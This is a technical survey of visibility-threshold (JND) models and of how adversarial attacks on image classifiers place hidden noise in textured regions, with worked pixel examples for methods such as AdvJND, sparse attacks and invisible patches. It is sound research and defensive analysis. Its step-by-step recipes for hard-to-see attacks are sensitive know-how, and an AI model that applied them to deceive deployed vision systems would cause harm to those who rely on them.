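The simplest models work directly on the code values of a grey version of the image. They start with a luminance term, A, which follows the Chou and Li curve. A depends on the average code value around the pixel, and is 3 levels at mid-grey and higher in the shadows.

The texture term, M, depends on the gradient, which is how steeply the code values change around the pixel. To find it, take the average of the three pixels on the right minus the average of the three on the left, then do the same for the pixels below and above. The gradient G is the square root of the sum of the two squares. The texture term is

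M = 1.84 × G^2.4 / (G² + 26²)

in code values. Its constants come from a fit to thresholds measured in masking experiments. For steep gradients, M grows as G^0.4. That is close to the exponent of 0.32 that fits Chandler and colleagues' thresholds on edges, and far below the 0.92 that fits their textures.

The last step combines the two terms:

limit = A + M − 0.3 × (the smaller of A and M)

Subtracting 0.3 times the smaller of A and M counts the larger term in full and the smaller one at 70%. This is a compromise between adding both in full, which would assume that brightness and texture hide noise independently, and keeping only the larger, which would assume that their effects overlap completely. Wu and colleagues took the figure of 0.3 from a 2005 model for video coding.

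### Three patches worked by hand

A patch of 5 by 5 pixels is the smallest that lets us calculate the limit for its central pixel. The sky patch below is perfectly flat. The edge patch shows a slightly blurred vertical boundary, and the gravel patch contains the same 25 code values as the edge patch in a different order.

| Row | Sky | Edge | Gravel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 128 128 128 128 | 88 88 128 168 168 | 88 168 88 88 128 |
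| 2 | 128 128 128 128 128 | 88 88 128 168 168 | 168 88 88 168 168 |
| 3 | 128 128 128 128 128 | 88 88 128 168 168 | 128 88 168 168 88 |
| 4 | 128 128 128 128 128 | 88 88 128 168 168 | 88 168 128 88 88 |
| 5 | 128 128 128 128 128 | 88 88 128 168 168 | 168 128 128 168 168 |

All three patches average 128, so the luminance term is 3.0 for each. The sky patch has zero gradient, so its limit stays at 3.0 levels.

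At the centre of the edge, the pixels on the right average 168 and those on the left 88. The gradient is therefore 80, which makes the texture term 9.6. The limit is 9.6 + 0.7 × 3.0, or 11.7 levels.

On the gravel, the pixels to the right of the centre average 141.3 and those to the left average 114.7, a difference of 26.7. The averages below and above the centre differ by 13.3. These two differences give a gradient of 29.8, a texture term of 4.1 and a limit of 6.2 levels.

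The recipe allows almost twice as much noise on the edge as on the gravel, even though people's thresholds for seeing noise are about four times higher on textures than on edges of similar contrast. This happens because the recipe averages over three pixels. Along an edge all three have the same value, but in gravel, light and dark pixels partly cancel out.

The limit falls quickly away from the edge. It is 8.0 levels one pixel into the light side and 3.8 levels two pixels in, where the gradient is zero. This agrees with the evidence that people look for noise in the plain areas beside an outline.

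### Counting directions

Earlier models tried to correct the allowance at edges. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Face Recognition System* (2022) describes one that added edge information to the texture term and another that split the image to give edges and textures separate terms. Wu and colleagues object that some textures are regular too. In their example photograph, the model that separates edges from textures protects the outlines of buildings but puts visible noise on a fence.

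Their own model measures irregularity by counting directions. Each pixel's gradient points some way, and the model counts how many different directions occur among the nine pixels of a 3-by-3 neighbourhood, with directions sorted into bins 12 degrees wide. They chose that width because gratings mask each other strongly only when their orientations differ by less than about 12 degrees. If N is the count, the pattern term is

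P = log₂(1 + G) × 0.8 × N^2.7 / (N² + 0.01)

and the larger of M and P replaces M in the combination rule.

On the edge patch, every gradient points the same way, so N is 1. On the gravel, the gradients at the nine pixels point in seven different directions, so N is 7.

| At the central pixel | Sky | Edge | Gravel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, G | 0 | 80 | 29.8 |
| Texture term, M | 0 | 9.6 | 4.1 |
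| Limit from the simple recipe (levels) | 3.0 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Number of directions, N | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Pattern term, P | 0 | 5.0 | 15.4 |
| Limit with pattern complexity (levels) | 3.0 | 11.7 | 17.6 |

The order is now right, and two of the limits look plausible. Chandler and colleagues' thresholds, adjusted for several frequency bands, implied 2 to 3 levels on a flat patch and about 20 on the strongest textures. But the limit for gravel is still only 1.5 times the limit for the edge. The pattern term also grows too slowly with contrast. Doubling the gravel's contrast raises the term by 20%, whereas thresholds on textures rise by about 90%.

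The formula has a more awkward problem with very faint patterns. Suppose the gravel pattern's pixels differ from 128 by at most one level, as camera noise might cause on a clear sky. The directions are unchanged, so N is still 7, and the limit comes out at 4.8 levels instead of 3.0. Chandler and colleagues' flattest patches varied by about this much and hid no more than plain grey does. A program that applies the formula to real skies has to ignore gradients below some floor, and the published formula has none. The published formula also omits the "+ 3" in the lower branch of the luminance curve, as does the version that Wang and colleagues printed.

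To test the model, Wu and colleagues showed 49 people pairs of noisy photographs, each made with a different map, and asked which looked better and by how much, on a scale up to 3. On average, photographs made with the new map were rated 0.37 points better than those made with the team's own 2013 model, 0.75 better than those made with the model that separates edges from textures, and more than a point better than those made with either of two frequency-domain models. Opinions varied a lot, with standard deviations often near 1.

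Before such a comparison, they multiply each map by a constant so that the total noise is equal. In their example images, the root-mean-square change is about 12 levels, well above what a flat area can hide. The comparison therefore shows which map distributes noise better, but gives little evidence about whether 17.6 levels is the right limit for gravel. *Full RGB Just Noticeable Difference (JND) Modelling* (2022), which proposes a rival map, finds that at a similar noise level the 2017 model puts too much noise in complex regions and causes obvious distortion there.

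### From grey to colour

The grey limit must be converted into three limits, one per colour channel. Fernandez, Douze and colleagues (2022), in *Active Image Indexing*, alter photographs slightly so that search engines can find copies of them more reliably. They multiply the simple recipe's map by 0.24 for red, 0.12 for green and 0.63 for blue, in inverse proportion to each channel's share of brightness, and then usually multiply the results by 3. On the sky patch, this gives limits of 2.2, 1.1 and 5.7 levels. If all three channels change by their full limits in the same direction, the brightness changes by about 2 levels, which is within the grey limit.

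Their example fits the measured thresholds. With a uniform limit of 4 levels, the change is visible on sea and sky. When the map shapes the change, it reaches 23 levels in places but is much harder to see, even though its root-mean-square size is larger (4.9 levels compared with 3.9). This comparison is based on the researchers' own judgement of one image rather than a viewing test.

They also replace the gradient filter with the Sobel filter but keep the constants 1.84 and 26. In its common unscaled form, the Sobel filter gives gradients four times as large, which would nearly double the texture term at the centre of the edge patch. Anyone who borrows the formula needs to check that the constants suit the filter.

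### The frequency-domain recipe

JPEG compression works on 8-by-8 blocks rather than single pixels. It applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a uniform grey to a very fine checkerboard. Each pattern has a coefficient that gives its strength. Rounding the coefficients adds errors in the form of these patterns, so engineers needed a threshold for every coefficient. Watson (1993) sets out how to get these thresholds in *DCT quantization matrices visually optimized for individual images*.

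It begins with a base threshold from the contrast sensitivity function. Albert Ahumada and Heidi Peterson supplied the usual formula, and Deng and Karam (2020), in *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition*, list its constants:

log₁₀ T = log₁₀(T_min / (0.7 + 0.3 cos²θ)) + K × (log₁₀(f / f_min))²

Here T is the threshold in cd/m², f is the fineness of the pattern, and f_min is the fineness that people see best. T_min is the threshold at f_min, and K sets how fast the threshold rises on either side of f_min. The angle θ is zero for horizontal and vertical patterns and 90 degrees for exact diagonals, whose thresholds are 1.4 times as high.

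At mid-grey on the reference display, T_min is 0.26 cd/m², f_min is 4.3 cycles per degree and K is 2.6. In code values, the threshold amplitude of a wave is about 0.3 levels at 4.6 cycles per degree, 2.5 levels at 16 cycles per degree, and 11 levels for the finest diagonal pattern.

Watson then corrects for brightness by multiplying each base threshold by the ratio of the block's average code value to the screen's average, raised to the power 0.649. Darker blocks therefore get lower thresholds, whereas the pixel-domain curve gives them higher ones. The two methods also disagree on the reference display, where at code value 30 the Ahumada and Peterson formula reduces the lowest threshold, in code values, to two-thirds of its mid-grey level, while the Chou and Li curve raises its threshold to nearly four times the mid-grey level.

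The final correction is for contrast masking. If t is the threshold so far and c is the coefficient already present in the photograph, the masked threshold is

m = the larger of t and |c|^0.7 × t^0.3

With an exponent of 0.7, a coefficient at ten times its threshold raises that threshold fivefold. This exponent is close to the values Legge and Foley measured with stripes and Winkler and Süsstrunk measured with noise on photographs.

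In this version, each coefficient masks only itself, which separates edges from gravel without counting directions. In a block with code values of 88 on its left half and 168 on its right, only four of the 63 non-uniform patterns have nonzero coefficients, so the other 59 stay at their base thresholds. Random gravel with the same spread of code values as the patch above has, on average, a coefficient of about 36 for every pattern, which is enough to raise nearly all the thresholds.

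The weakness is that each pattern fills the whole block. For the broadest of the edge's four patterns, the allowed amplitude rises from 0.5 to 13 levels, and most of the added noise would fall on the plain areas beside the boundary. Both frequency-domain models that Wu and colleagues tested caused this kind of damage, leaving noticeable distortion around the outlines of buildings.

### What the maps leave out

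The pixel-domain recipe doesn't include viewing distance, so its limits are the same for someone across the room and someone close to the screen. The frequency-domain recipe accounts for distance because f is in cycles per degree. Peterson and colleagues took the original measurements at one viewing distance and several brightness levels, as Watson notes in *Visually optimal DCT quantization matrices for individual images*. Watson, Solomon and colleagues later measured thresholds at 16, 32 and 64 pixels per degree in *DCT Basis Function Visibility*. The model in *A visual detection model for DCT coefficient quantization* also accounts for stray light on the screen, which matters a lot in dark areas.

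A limit for each pixel also does not account for how neighbouring pixels change together. On the sky patch, the map allows a change of 3 levels whatever the pattern. By castleCSF's thresholds, this limit is more than three times too strict for a checkerboard of single pixels and ten times too loose for one of eight-pixel squares. Random pixel noise falls between these two patterns, so 3 levels works reasonably well for it. The same limit would be much too loose for the coarse noise that attacks produce against adversarially trained networks.

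Many changes that are invisible one at a time can also be visible together. Watson handles this by dividing each error by its masked threshold, which gives a ratio d, and then pooling the ratios over all the blocks:

p = (d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + …)^(1/4)

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 784 blocks. If a coefficient has the same ratio in all of them, p is 784^(1/4), or 5.3, times that ratio. To keep p at 1, each error must stay below a fifth of its own threshold. When Watson applied the method to a standard test photograph and aimed for no visible loss, most of the rounding steps were 0.15 to 0.25 of the size that thresholds for single errors would permit, even though masking allowed larger errors.

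The pixel-domain maps have no such step. An attacker who uses every pixel's full allowance relies on constants that researchers fitted to thresholds for separate patterns, and hopes that errors in different directions cancel out. Adversarial noise is also hard for the frequency-domain method to handle, because it can change all 64 coefficients of a block at once. Watson's method pools errors across blocks, but then takes only the largest of the 64 pooled values, to save computing time.

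### Maps learned from data

Since about 2020, much of the work on JND maps has used neural networks instead of formulas, in the hope that they will capture effects nobody has written down and the way several effects interact. Training data is hard to collect because measuring a threshold at every point of a photograph takes far too long. Most collections instead record one value per image, the strongest compression at which people still see no change. *SG-JND* (2024) predicts that value directly, and argues that models which treat each pixel or frequency separately may miss the threshold for the whole picture. A single value per image is useful for compression, but an attacker can't use it to decide where to put the noise.

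*DDJND*, a 2025 paper by Wang, Li and Xie, predicts a full map with a network that uses both the pixels and the DCT coefficients. It compares this network with six other models, from 2009 to 2024, by adding the same total amount of noise according to each model's map and scoring the noisy images against the originals with two automatic measures. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure (higher is better), and LPIPS compares a neural network's internal responses to the two images (lower is better).

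On images from the same collection as its training data, the new network has an SSIM of 0.928, just ahead of 0.925 for the best rival and 0.901 for the 2009 model. On LPIPS, where lower is better, that rival is well ahead, with 0.104 against 0.221. The new network leads on both measures in the two other JND collections.

These scores measure how well the maps agree with SSIM and LPIPS, neither of which can replace a human observer. In *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, Mantiuk (2025) tested 34 quality measures against basic properties of human vision. LPIPS could predict contrast masking, but SSIM put too much weight on fine detail. A map could therefore raise its SSIM score by moving noise from fine patterns to coarse ones, which people see more easily. However, Fernandez and colleagues found that for very small changes, LPIPS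 captured masking less well than the hand-built maps did.

A better test would be to predict the 1,080 thresholds that Alam and colleagues measured across 30 photographs. The comparison in *DDJND* doesn't include them, so it doesn't show whether the newest maps are closer to human thresholds than the old formulas are. Evidence from older learned models is mixed. *Learning Local Distortion Visibility From Image Quality Data-sets* (2018) trained a network on people's ratings of image quality, and the resulting visibility map predicted Alam and colleagues' thresholds about as well as a network trained on the thresholds themselves. But *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* (2018) tuned a model of vision to match quality ratings as closely as possible, and found that it no longer reproduced basic facts about masking. The paper's explanation is that rated photographs contain too few clear cases of one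 pattern hiding another, so a model can match the ratings without getting masking right.

Researchers have also begun to apply the term "just noticeable difference" to neural networks. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far a network's internal signals can change before its output does, with no human observer involved. An attacker needs nearly the reverse, a change that affects the network's output without people noticing it.

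## How do attacks place their noise in textured regions?

Since about 2018, several attacks have used a local measure of texture to place their noise. The measure can set the penalty for changing each pixel, scale each step, cap the change or guide a filter that smooths the noise.

These methods can be compared on the strip of pixels below, where sky on the left meets gravel on the right. An attack may change only the four lettered pixels, and the others supply their surroundings. Each pixel has the same code value in all three colour channels.

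| Row | Sky | Sky | Sky | Gravel | Gravel | Gravel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 160 | 160 | 160 | 90 | 130 | 80 |
| Middle | 160 | A: 160 | B: 160 | C: 130 | D: 80 | 120 |
| Bottom | 160 | 160 | 160 | 70 | 120 | 90 |

A has only sky around it and D has only gravel. B and C face each other across the boundary.

The attacker also needs to know how each pixel affects the network. Suppose the attack's gain gᵢ from brightening pixel i by one level is 6 for A, 3 for B, −2 for C and 4 for D. A negative gain means that darkening the pixel helps. FGSM with an ε of 8 levels uses only the signs of these gains, so it changes the pixels by +8, +8, −8 and +8. The largest gain comes from A, where people would see the noise most easily.

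### Texture as a price

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, put a price on each change. They divide the change to a pixel by the standard deviation of the 3-by-3 block around it, then add up the results:

visibility = Σ |δᵢ| / SDᵢ

The attack ranks pixels by how much they gain per unit of visibility,

priorityᵢ = |gᵢ| × SDᵢ

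and changes those at the top of the list by a small fixed amount. It then recalculates the ranking and repeats until the total visibility reaches a limit. (Read literally, the published formula keeps the sign of g, which would rule out darkening any pixel.)

In the strip, the standard deviations are 0 for A, 33.1 for B, 33.3 for C and 22.3 for D. The priorities are therefore 0, 99, 67 and 89. If the attack changes two pixels per step, it brightens B and D. With the published step of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, each rises by 2.6 levels. Dividing each rise by the pixel's standard deviation and adding the results gives a visibility score of 0.19. The same change to a single sky pixel whose surroundings had a standard deviation of one level would score 2.6, more than 13 times as much.

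The penalty protects A but makes B the first choice for noise, because gravel fills a third of B's block. Dividing by the standard deviation also assumes that twice the variation hides twice the noise. That is nearly right for the textures that Chandler and colleagues tested, but it allows too much noise on edges.

Luo and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs only 32 pixels wide. The noise had an average visibility score of 45 on the digits and 52 on the photographs, compared with 80 and 92 for an older attack that pushes a few pixels to their maximum value. But the new attack is designed to keep this score low, so a low score doesn't show that people would fail to notice the noise.

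The attack also widens the gap between the network's probabilities for the target label and the strongest alternative, to make the result more durable. When all attacks had the same visibility limit, 76% of its images still produced the target label after JPEG compression, compared with 52% for iterative FGSM.

*GreedyFool* adds brightness and colour to the visibility penalty. It weights each channel by its share of brightness, so a change to blue is penalised less than an equal change to green. It also works without the network's gradient, by trying changes and observing how far the network's confidence falls. It generates these changes by differential evolution, which mixes earlier changes and keeps the results that work better. The attack has no limit on total visibility and can keep adding noise until it succeeds, so its 100% success rate doesn't show that the noise stays hidden.

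### Texture as a step size

Many attacks change every pixel by the same small amount at each step. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, give each pixel its own step size:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + s × Eᵢ × sign(gᵢ)

where x is the pixel's value, s is the basic step and E is a strength between 0 and 1. They calculate E from the local entropy,

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of nearby pixels that have a particular grey value. Entropy is zero if all the pixels are the same and highest if they all differ.

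For 3-by-3 blocks in the strip, the entropy is 0 bits for A, 1.4 for B, 2.4 for C and 2.3 for D. Dividing by 3.2 bits, the maximum for nine pixels, gives strengths of 0, 0.46, 0.76 and 0.72. With a basic step of one level, these strengths are also the sizes of the changes in levels. B now gets less noise than the gravel because six of the nine pixels in its block have the same value.

However, entropy does not depend on how far apart the pixel values are. A patch of nine sky pixels with nine different values between 156 and 164 has the maximum entropy, although it looks almost plain. Sorting similar values into the same bin reduces this problem.

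For their main experiment, Göpfert and colleagues turned the strengths into an on-off mask that let the attack change only pixels with an entropy above 4.2. If they measured entropy in bits, a block needs at least 19 different grey values to exceed that threshold, so it must be larger than 3 by 3 pixels. The attack changed the allowed pixels by about one level at a time until the network's confidence in the target label reached 99%. It could take up to 1,000 steps, with no effective limit ε on the total change, so the noise in busy areas could grow large.

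The method works only if changing part of the image is enough to fool the network. Göpfert and colleagues tested three maps whose average strengths were 43%, 14% and 4% of full strength. The attacks took 14, 17 and 86 iterations to make the network choose "slug" with more than 99% certainty. Multiplying average strength by iterations gives about 6.0, 2.4 and 3.4 full steps per pixel. The attack with the smallest reach took six times as many iterations as the one with the largest, but it didn't need more change overall. It concentrated the change, because a pixel at full strength could move 86 steps rather than 14.

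These three maps came from Perlin noise, a random cloud-like pattern, not entropy. They show that an attack can work when its noise is confined to a small part of an image, but not that the textured part is always enough.

### Texture as a limit

*AdvJND*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses a JND map to distribute noise below an ordinary ε. The change to each pixel is

δᵢ = ε × sign(gᵢ) × (Jᵢ / J_max)²

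where J is the pixel's JND estimate and J_max is the largest estimate in the image. The attack then cuts any change smaller than ε/2 to a quarter of its size. An iterative version repeats the calculation with the altered image as its starting point.

For the strip, the simple pixel-domain recipe takes the larger of the luminance and texture terms, which gives estimates of 3.8, 8.3, 7.0 and 4.8 levels for pixels A to D. With an ε of 8 levels, the formula changes them by +1.7, +8.0, −5.7 and +2.7. The cut then reduces A's change to +0.4 and D's to +0.7, while B keeps the full 8 levels. D's change is so small because the light and dark pixels around it cancel out in the recipe's gradient.

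Squaring the map also doubles the exponent of the recipe's texture term, from 0.4 to 0.8 for steep gradients. The larger exponent fits the measured thresholds better on textures but worse on edges.

Squaring and rescaling also discard the map's absolute values, so the pixel with the largest JND always receives the full ε, even when ε is 51 levels, the largest that Zhang and colleagues tested. Comparing example images, they judged that images from the iterative attack at that setting looked about as clean as images with uniform noise at 2.6 levels. They also found that the map helped less with pictures of clothes on plain backgrounds, which have little texture.

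Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, set a true limit for each pixel. They measure the standard deviation of the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, then do the same vertically. The limit depends on the smaller of the two:

|δᵢ| ≤ κ × xᵢ × √(the smaller of σ_horizontal and σ_vertical)

where both standard deviations are on a scale from 0 to 1 and κ sets the overall strength. Along a vertical edge, the pixels above and below are the same, so the vertical deviation is zero and the attack can't touch the pixel.

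This rule leaves B unchanged because its column is all sky. C has deviations of 33.0 levels horizontally and 24.9 vertically, while D has 21.6 in both directions. With κ at 0.4, the value Croce and Hein used for colour photographs, the limits are 16 levels for C and 9 for D. The limit is a fraction of the code value, so D's is lower mostly because D is darker. Scaling the channels this way also roughly preserves the pixel's colour.

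The square root makes the rule allow more noise where variation is faint than it otherwise would. If a sky pixel at code value 160 has a deviation of one level in both directions, its limit is 4.0 levels. Judging by Chandler and colleagues' thresholds, that is about the most a nearly flat patch can hide. An exponent of one half is also close to the one that fits their data for structures, such as hands and flowers.

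The rule keeps noise off an edge only if the edge runs along the rows or columns of pixels. On the edge of a slanted roof or a mountain ridge, pixel values change along both rows and columns, so the noise limit can be as high as on gravel.

Croce and Hein also try to change as few pixels as possible. One version of their attack brightens and darkens each pixel in turn as far as its limit allows, then ranks these changes by their effect on the network. It tries random combinations of the changes, favouring those near the top of the list, and uses more and more pixels until a combination works. In the strip, brightening D gains 37 and darkening C gains 33, so D comes first.

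In one ImageNet photograph, this attack changed 2.7% of the pixels. Without the limits, changing 0.04% was enough, but those pixels stood out. In a test on CIFAR-10, the attacks could change up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels. A gradient-based version reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 88% to 28%, and the search version reduced it to 52%. The gradient-based version always changed as many pixels as it was allowed, whereas the search version usually needed only a few.

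Karli, Sen and Temizel (2022), in *Improving Perceptual Quality of Adversarial Images Using Perceptual Distance Minimization*, use the same measure of variation as a weight. They divide the variation map by its L2 norm and multiply the noise from any attack by the result. On a 299 × 299 image with even texture, every weight would be 1/299, so the attacker would have to raise ε greatly to compensate. Karli, Sen and Temizel therefore compare attacks at the same success rate instead of the same ε.

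At a success rate of 60% against a standard classifier, the weights halved the LPIPS score of FGSM, from 0.0044 to 0.0022. They helped an iterative attack less, reducing its score from 0.0040 to 0.0031 at a success rate of 90%. The published procedure may contribute to this smaller gain, because it multiplies all the accumulated noise by the weights at every iteration, so noise from early steps fades. The L2 norm of the noise went up in both cases. Weighting also gave lower LPIPS scores than using the map as a cap, as Croce and Hein do. But LPIPS is a poor guide to masking when changes are very small, so these scores are weak evidence about what people see.

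### A gate on small images

Ho and Wookey use the simplest limit, under which FGSM either changes a pixel in full or leaves it unchanged. For each colour channel, they compare the pixel with the average of its upper and lower neighbours, and with the average of its left and right neighbours. They keep the smaller of the two differences, then take the largest value across the three channels. FGSM may change the pixel only if that value exceeds 0.01, which is about 2.6 8-bit levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

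In the strip, the scores are 0 for A and B, 10 levels for C and 45 for D. The gate therefore leaves the sky unchanged and changes C and D by the full 8 levels. One weakness of the score is that a pixel exactly halfway between its neighbours gets zero, even if those neighbours differ greatly.

A second rule keeps the noise from looking colourful by allowing a change only where the gradients for red, green and blue have the same sign. If the signs were independent, only a quarter of the busy pixels would meet this rule.

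Ho and Wookey tried the attack on 100 photographs from CIFAR-10 and judged the results themselves. They couldn't distinguish most of the ordinary FGSM images from the originals, so only a handful were useful for comparison. In some of these, FGSM had put coloured speckle on smooth areas, and the gated attack looked better because it moved the noise to busy areas.

In other photographs, it looked worse because there were too few busy pixels, so the attack made large changes to the few that passed the gate. This can easily happen in an image 32 pixels wide, and it is more likely when two rules each exclude many pixels. Ho and Wookey suggest replacing the gate with a gradual limit that permits small changes in smooth areas and larger ones in busy areas.

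### Noise as smooth as the image

All these methods move noise away from the sky. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, leave noise there but remove its grain. Their filter links neighbouring pixels, strongly if their colours are similar and weakly if they differ. Given raw noise z, it finds the smoothed noise r that minimises

α Σ wᵢⱼ (rᵢ − rⱼ)² + (1 − α) Σ (rᵢ − zᵢ)²

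where w is the strength of the link between two neighbours. The first sum penalises differences between linked pixels, and the second keeps the result close to the raw noise. As α approaches 1, the smoothing becomes stronger. (The published formula also scales the noise by each pixel's total link strength.)

The simplest version of the attack filters the gradient before each step:

x ← clip(x + s × r / ‖r‖)

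where z is now the gradient g, ‖r‖ is the L2 norm of r, and clipping keeps the code values within their range.

Suppose α is 0.95, A and B have a link of strength 1, and the other links are too weak to matter. The filter turns gains of 6, 3, −2 and 4 into 4.5, 4.5, −2 and 4. Scaled to an L2 norm of 8 levels, the step is +4.7, +4.6, −2.1 and +4.1. The two sky pixels, A and B, brighten by almost the same amount, so no grain appears between them.

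A better version includes smoothness in the search for the smallest change that works. Zhang and colleagues added smoothness to an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the average L2 norm of the noise fell from 4.91 to 3.00, while the success rate stayed at 99%. For images 299 pixels wide, that means the root-mean-square change fell from 2.4 levels to 1.5.

Surprisingly, the extra restriction makes the noise smaller. The original attack was probably far from its optimum, since an L2 version of PGD reached a norm of 1.80 on the same photographs without any smoothing. Adding the simple filter to PGD raised the norm to 2.10 and lowered the success rate from 100% to 96%.

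The attack also does worse on some images. One of its largest distortions was on a photograph with flat stripes. The noise had to be nearly constant along each stripe, which left few possible patterns.

To test whether the noise is hidden, Zhang and colleagues magnify it without using the original image. They subtract a local average from every pixel and divide the remainder by

0.8 × local standard deviation + 0.2 × standard deviation of the whole image

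Dividing by the local deviation greatly amplifies any grain on a plain area, where that deviation is close to zero. In the example photograph, several popular attacks left obvious patterns after magnification, while the smoothed attack looked like the magnified original.

This test favours smooth noise, because subtracting the local average removes most of it. For example, on a plain mid-grey area, a filter of the published width would remove about nine-tenths of a wave with stripes 37 pixels wide and an amplitude of one level. On the reference display, that wave has a contrast of about 1.5%, nearly twice the castleCSF detection threshold. The magnification test is therefore good at finding grain but could miss broad patches of light and dark that people can see.

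### The pixel at the boundary

The table compares one step of each method on the strip. The noise sizes depend on the settings, so the useful comparison is how each method divides the noise among the four pixels.

| Method | A (sky) | B (sky at boundary) | C (gravel) | D (gravel) | Share on sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform ε | +8 | +8 | −8 | +8 | 50% |
| Price | 0 | +2.6 | 0 | +2.6 | 50% |
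| Entropy step | 0 | +0.5 | −0.8 | +0.7 | 24% |
| Scaled JND map | +0.4 | +8.0 | −5.7 | +0.7 | 57% |
| Limit by direction | 0 | 0 | −16 | +9 | 0% |
| Gate | 0 | 0 | −8 | +8 | 0% |
| Smoothing | +4.7 | +4.6 | −2.1 | +4.1 | 60% |

All the methods except smoothing agree on A, but they disagree on B. Human thresholds suggest that B should get an intermediate amount of noise, since a strong edge hides more noise than flat sky but less than a strong texture. The penalty and the scaled map allow too much noise in B, while the directional limit and the gate allow too little. An attacker loses little by allowing too little, since boundaries are a small part of most photographs.

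### Invisible patches

An adversarial patch concentrates the attack in one region and usually has no limit on the size of the change, so it tends to be conspicuous. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) uses texture to hide a patch that is 84 pixels wide and covers 14% of a 224-pixel image.

The attack first chooses where to put the patch, using a heat map of how much each area contributed to the network's original answer. It multiplies each pixel's value on this map by the pixel's local variation, measured almost exactly as Croce and Hein do, then adds up the products within the patch at every possible position. The position with the highest total has texture to hide the noise and also contributed strongly to the answer. Gravel that contributed little would score poorly, as would a smooth face that contributed a lot.

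The patch starts as an exact copy of the pixels it covers. Each step then changes them by

xᵢ ← xᵢ + s × gᵢ × xᵢ × (σᵢ + λ)

where g is the average gradient over the three colour channels, σ is the square root of the smaller directional deviation, and λ is a small constant. In the strip, A and B would hardly change, and D would brighten slightly more than C darkens. The attack also adds a version of the price of Luo and colleagues to the quantity it minimises, so texture affects the position of the patch, the size of each step and the total cost.

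Dutta and Zhang's patches made each of four networks label more than 99% of the ImageNet photographs tested as "toaster". The SSIM score within the patch area was between 0.90 and 0.98. A PGD attack confined to a patch, with an ε of 16/255, scored about 0.80 and succeeded with 71% to 99% of the photographs. Between 79% and 100% of the new patches still worked after one of six defences designed to find or remove patches had processed the image.

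Finding the position and optimising the patch took about 19 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor. Dutta and Zhang also note that their update does not account for what happens to neighbouring pixels, so a single pixel can become unnaturally bright or dark.

### Protecting artworks

Artists can add adversarial noise to their pictures to stop image generators from imitating their style. Imitators usually fine-tune a generator, which means training it further on a few of the artist's pictures. In *Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models*, Ahn, Ahn and colleagues (2024) found that protecting against this requires noise over the whole picture. They measured protection with FID, which is higher when the imitations differ more from the original artworks. FID was 299 with noise over the whole picture and 260 with noise over only the central area, because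 the generator could still learn the style from the parts without noise.

A gate or a mask would therefore leave an artwork exposed. Ahn and colleagues instead add a penalty to the attack,

penalty = the largest value of Mᵢ × |δᵢ|

where M is near 1 where people see changes easily and near 0 where they don't. Noise can then appear anywhere but is cheaper in some places than others.

One study tested five maps for placing the noise, based on luminance, contrast masking, the contrast sensitivity function, local standard deviation and entropy. On average, the five performed similarly. DISTS, a neural-network measure of image quality on which lower is better, fell from 0.212 with uniform noise to between 0.169 and 0.175, but protection also fell, from 299 to between 273 and 285. The best map varied by picture, so the full method learns a separate mixture of the five for each artwork. It also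 adjusts the noise's strength according to an estimate of how hard each area is to protect.

In a control experiment, Ahn and colleagues replaced the maps with random masks. DISTS hardly changed, at 0.170 compared with 0.171, but the protection score fell from 287 to 278. Uniform noise with the same protection as the random masks had a DISTS score of 0.181. So much of the improvement in quality came from the penalty itself or from uneven noise of any kind, while the maps added somewhat stronger protection at the same quality. DISTS may miss some of the benefit to human viewers.

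The penalty discourages noise where M is high, but another published formula multiplies the finished noise by the same M. Taken literally, that would strengthen the noise where people see it best, so one of the two formulas needs an inverted version of M.

### Marking images

Fernandez and colleagues alter a photograph before publication to help search engines find edited copies of it. These engines store a compressed description of each image, and editing can change a copy's description enough for the search to miss it. The alteration makes a match more likely by moving the photograph's description closer to the stored one.

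The altered image is

x + α × J × tanh(z)

where J is the JND map, α is a scale and z is a signal that the method adjusts by gradient descent. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1. A signal of 1 uses 76% of a pixel's allowance and a signal of 2 uses 96%, but no signal can exceed it. The method can therefore adjust z freely and never has to clip the noise back to its limits. Unlike the scaled map in *AdvJND*, this formula also preserves the absolute values of the JND estimates.

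After just ten steps of adjustment, the share of searches that returned the right original first rose by 40%. With α at its usual value of 3, a pixel can change by up to three times its estimated just-noticeable difference (JND). A separate penalty on the total squared change keeps most pixels well below that limit, and the root-mean-square change averaged only about 1.8 levels.

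## How do attacks use spatial frequency and colour to stay hidden?

An attacker can use a map of the textured areas to decide where to put noise. The attacker can also choose noise that is hard to see even on a plain background, because people see fine patterns and some colour changes poorly. This choice matters most for universal perturbations, since a fixed pattern can't follow the texture of every image it is added to.

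### One coefficient spreads over 64 pixels

In the discrete cosine transform (DCT), raising one of the 64 coefficients of an 8-by-8-pixel block by 10 adds a faint wave across the whole block, with an amplitude of 2.5 levels for most patterns. Conversely, changing a single pixel by 8 levels alters all 64 coefficients, each by at most 2.

A limit of 10 levels per pixel constrains the 64 patterns almost equally, because the maximum for each coefficient is between 66 and 80. Human thresholds vary far more than that between patterns. Unlike a per-pixel limit, a separate limit for each coefficient can follow these thresholds.

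### Deng and Karam's limits

Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, build a universal perturbation in this way:

1. Convert a training photograph to DCT coefficients.
2. If the current perturbation doesn't yet fool the network on this photograph, find a small extra change to the coefficients that does, and add it to the perturbation.
3. Cut back any coefficient of the perturbation that exceeds its own limit.
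4. Repeat with the next photograph, usually going through a set of 10,000 five times.

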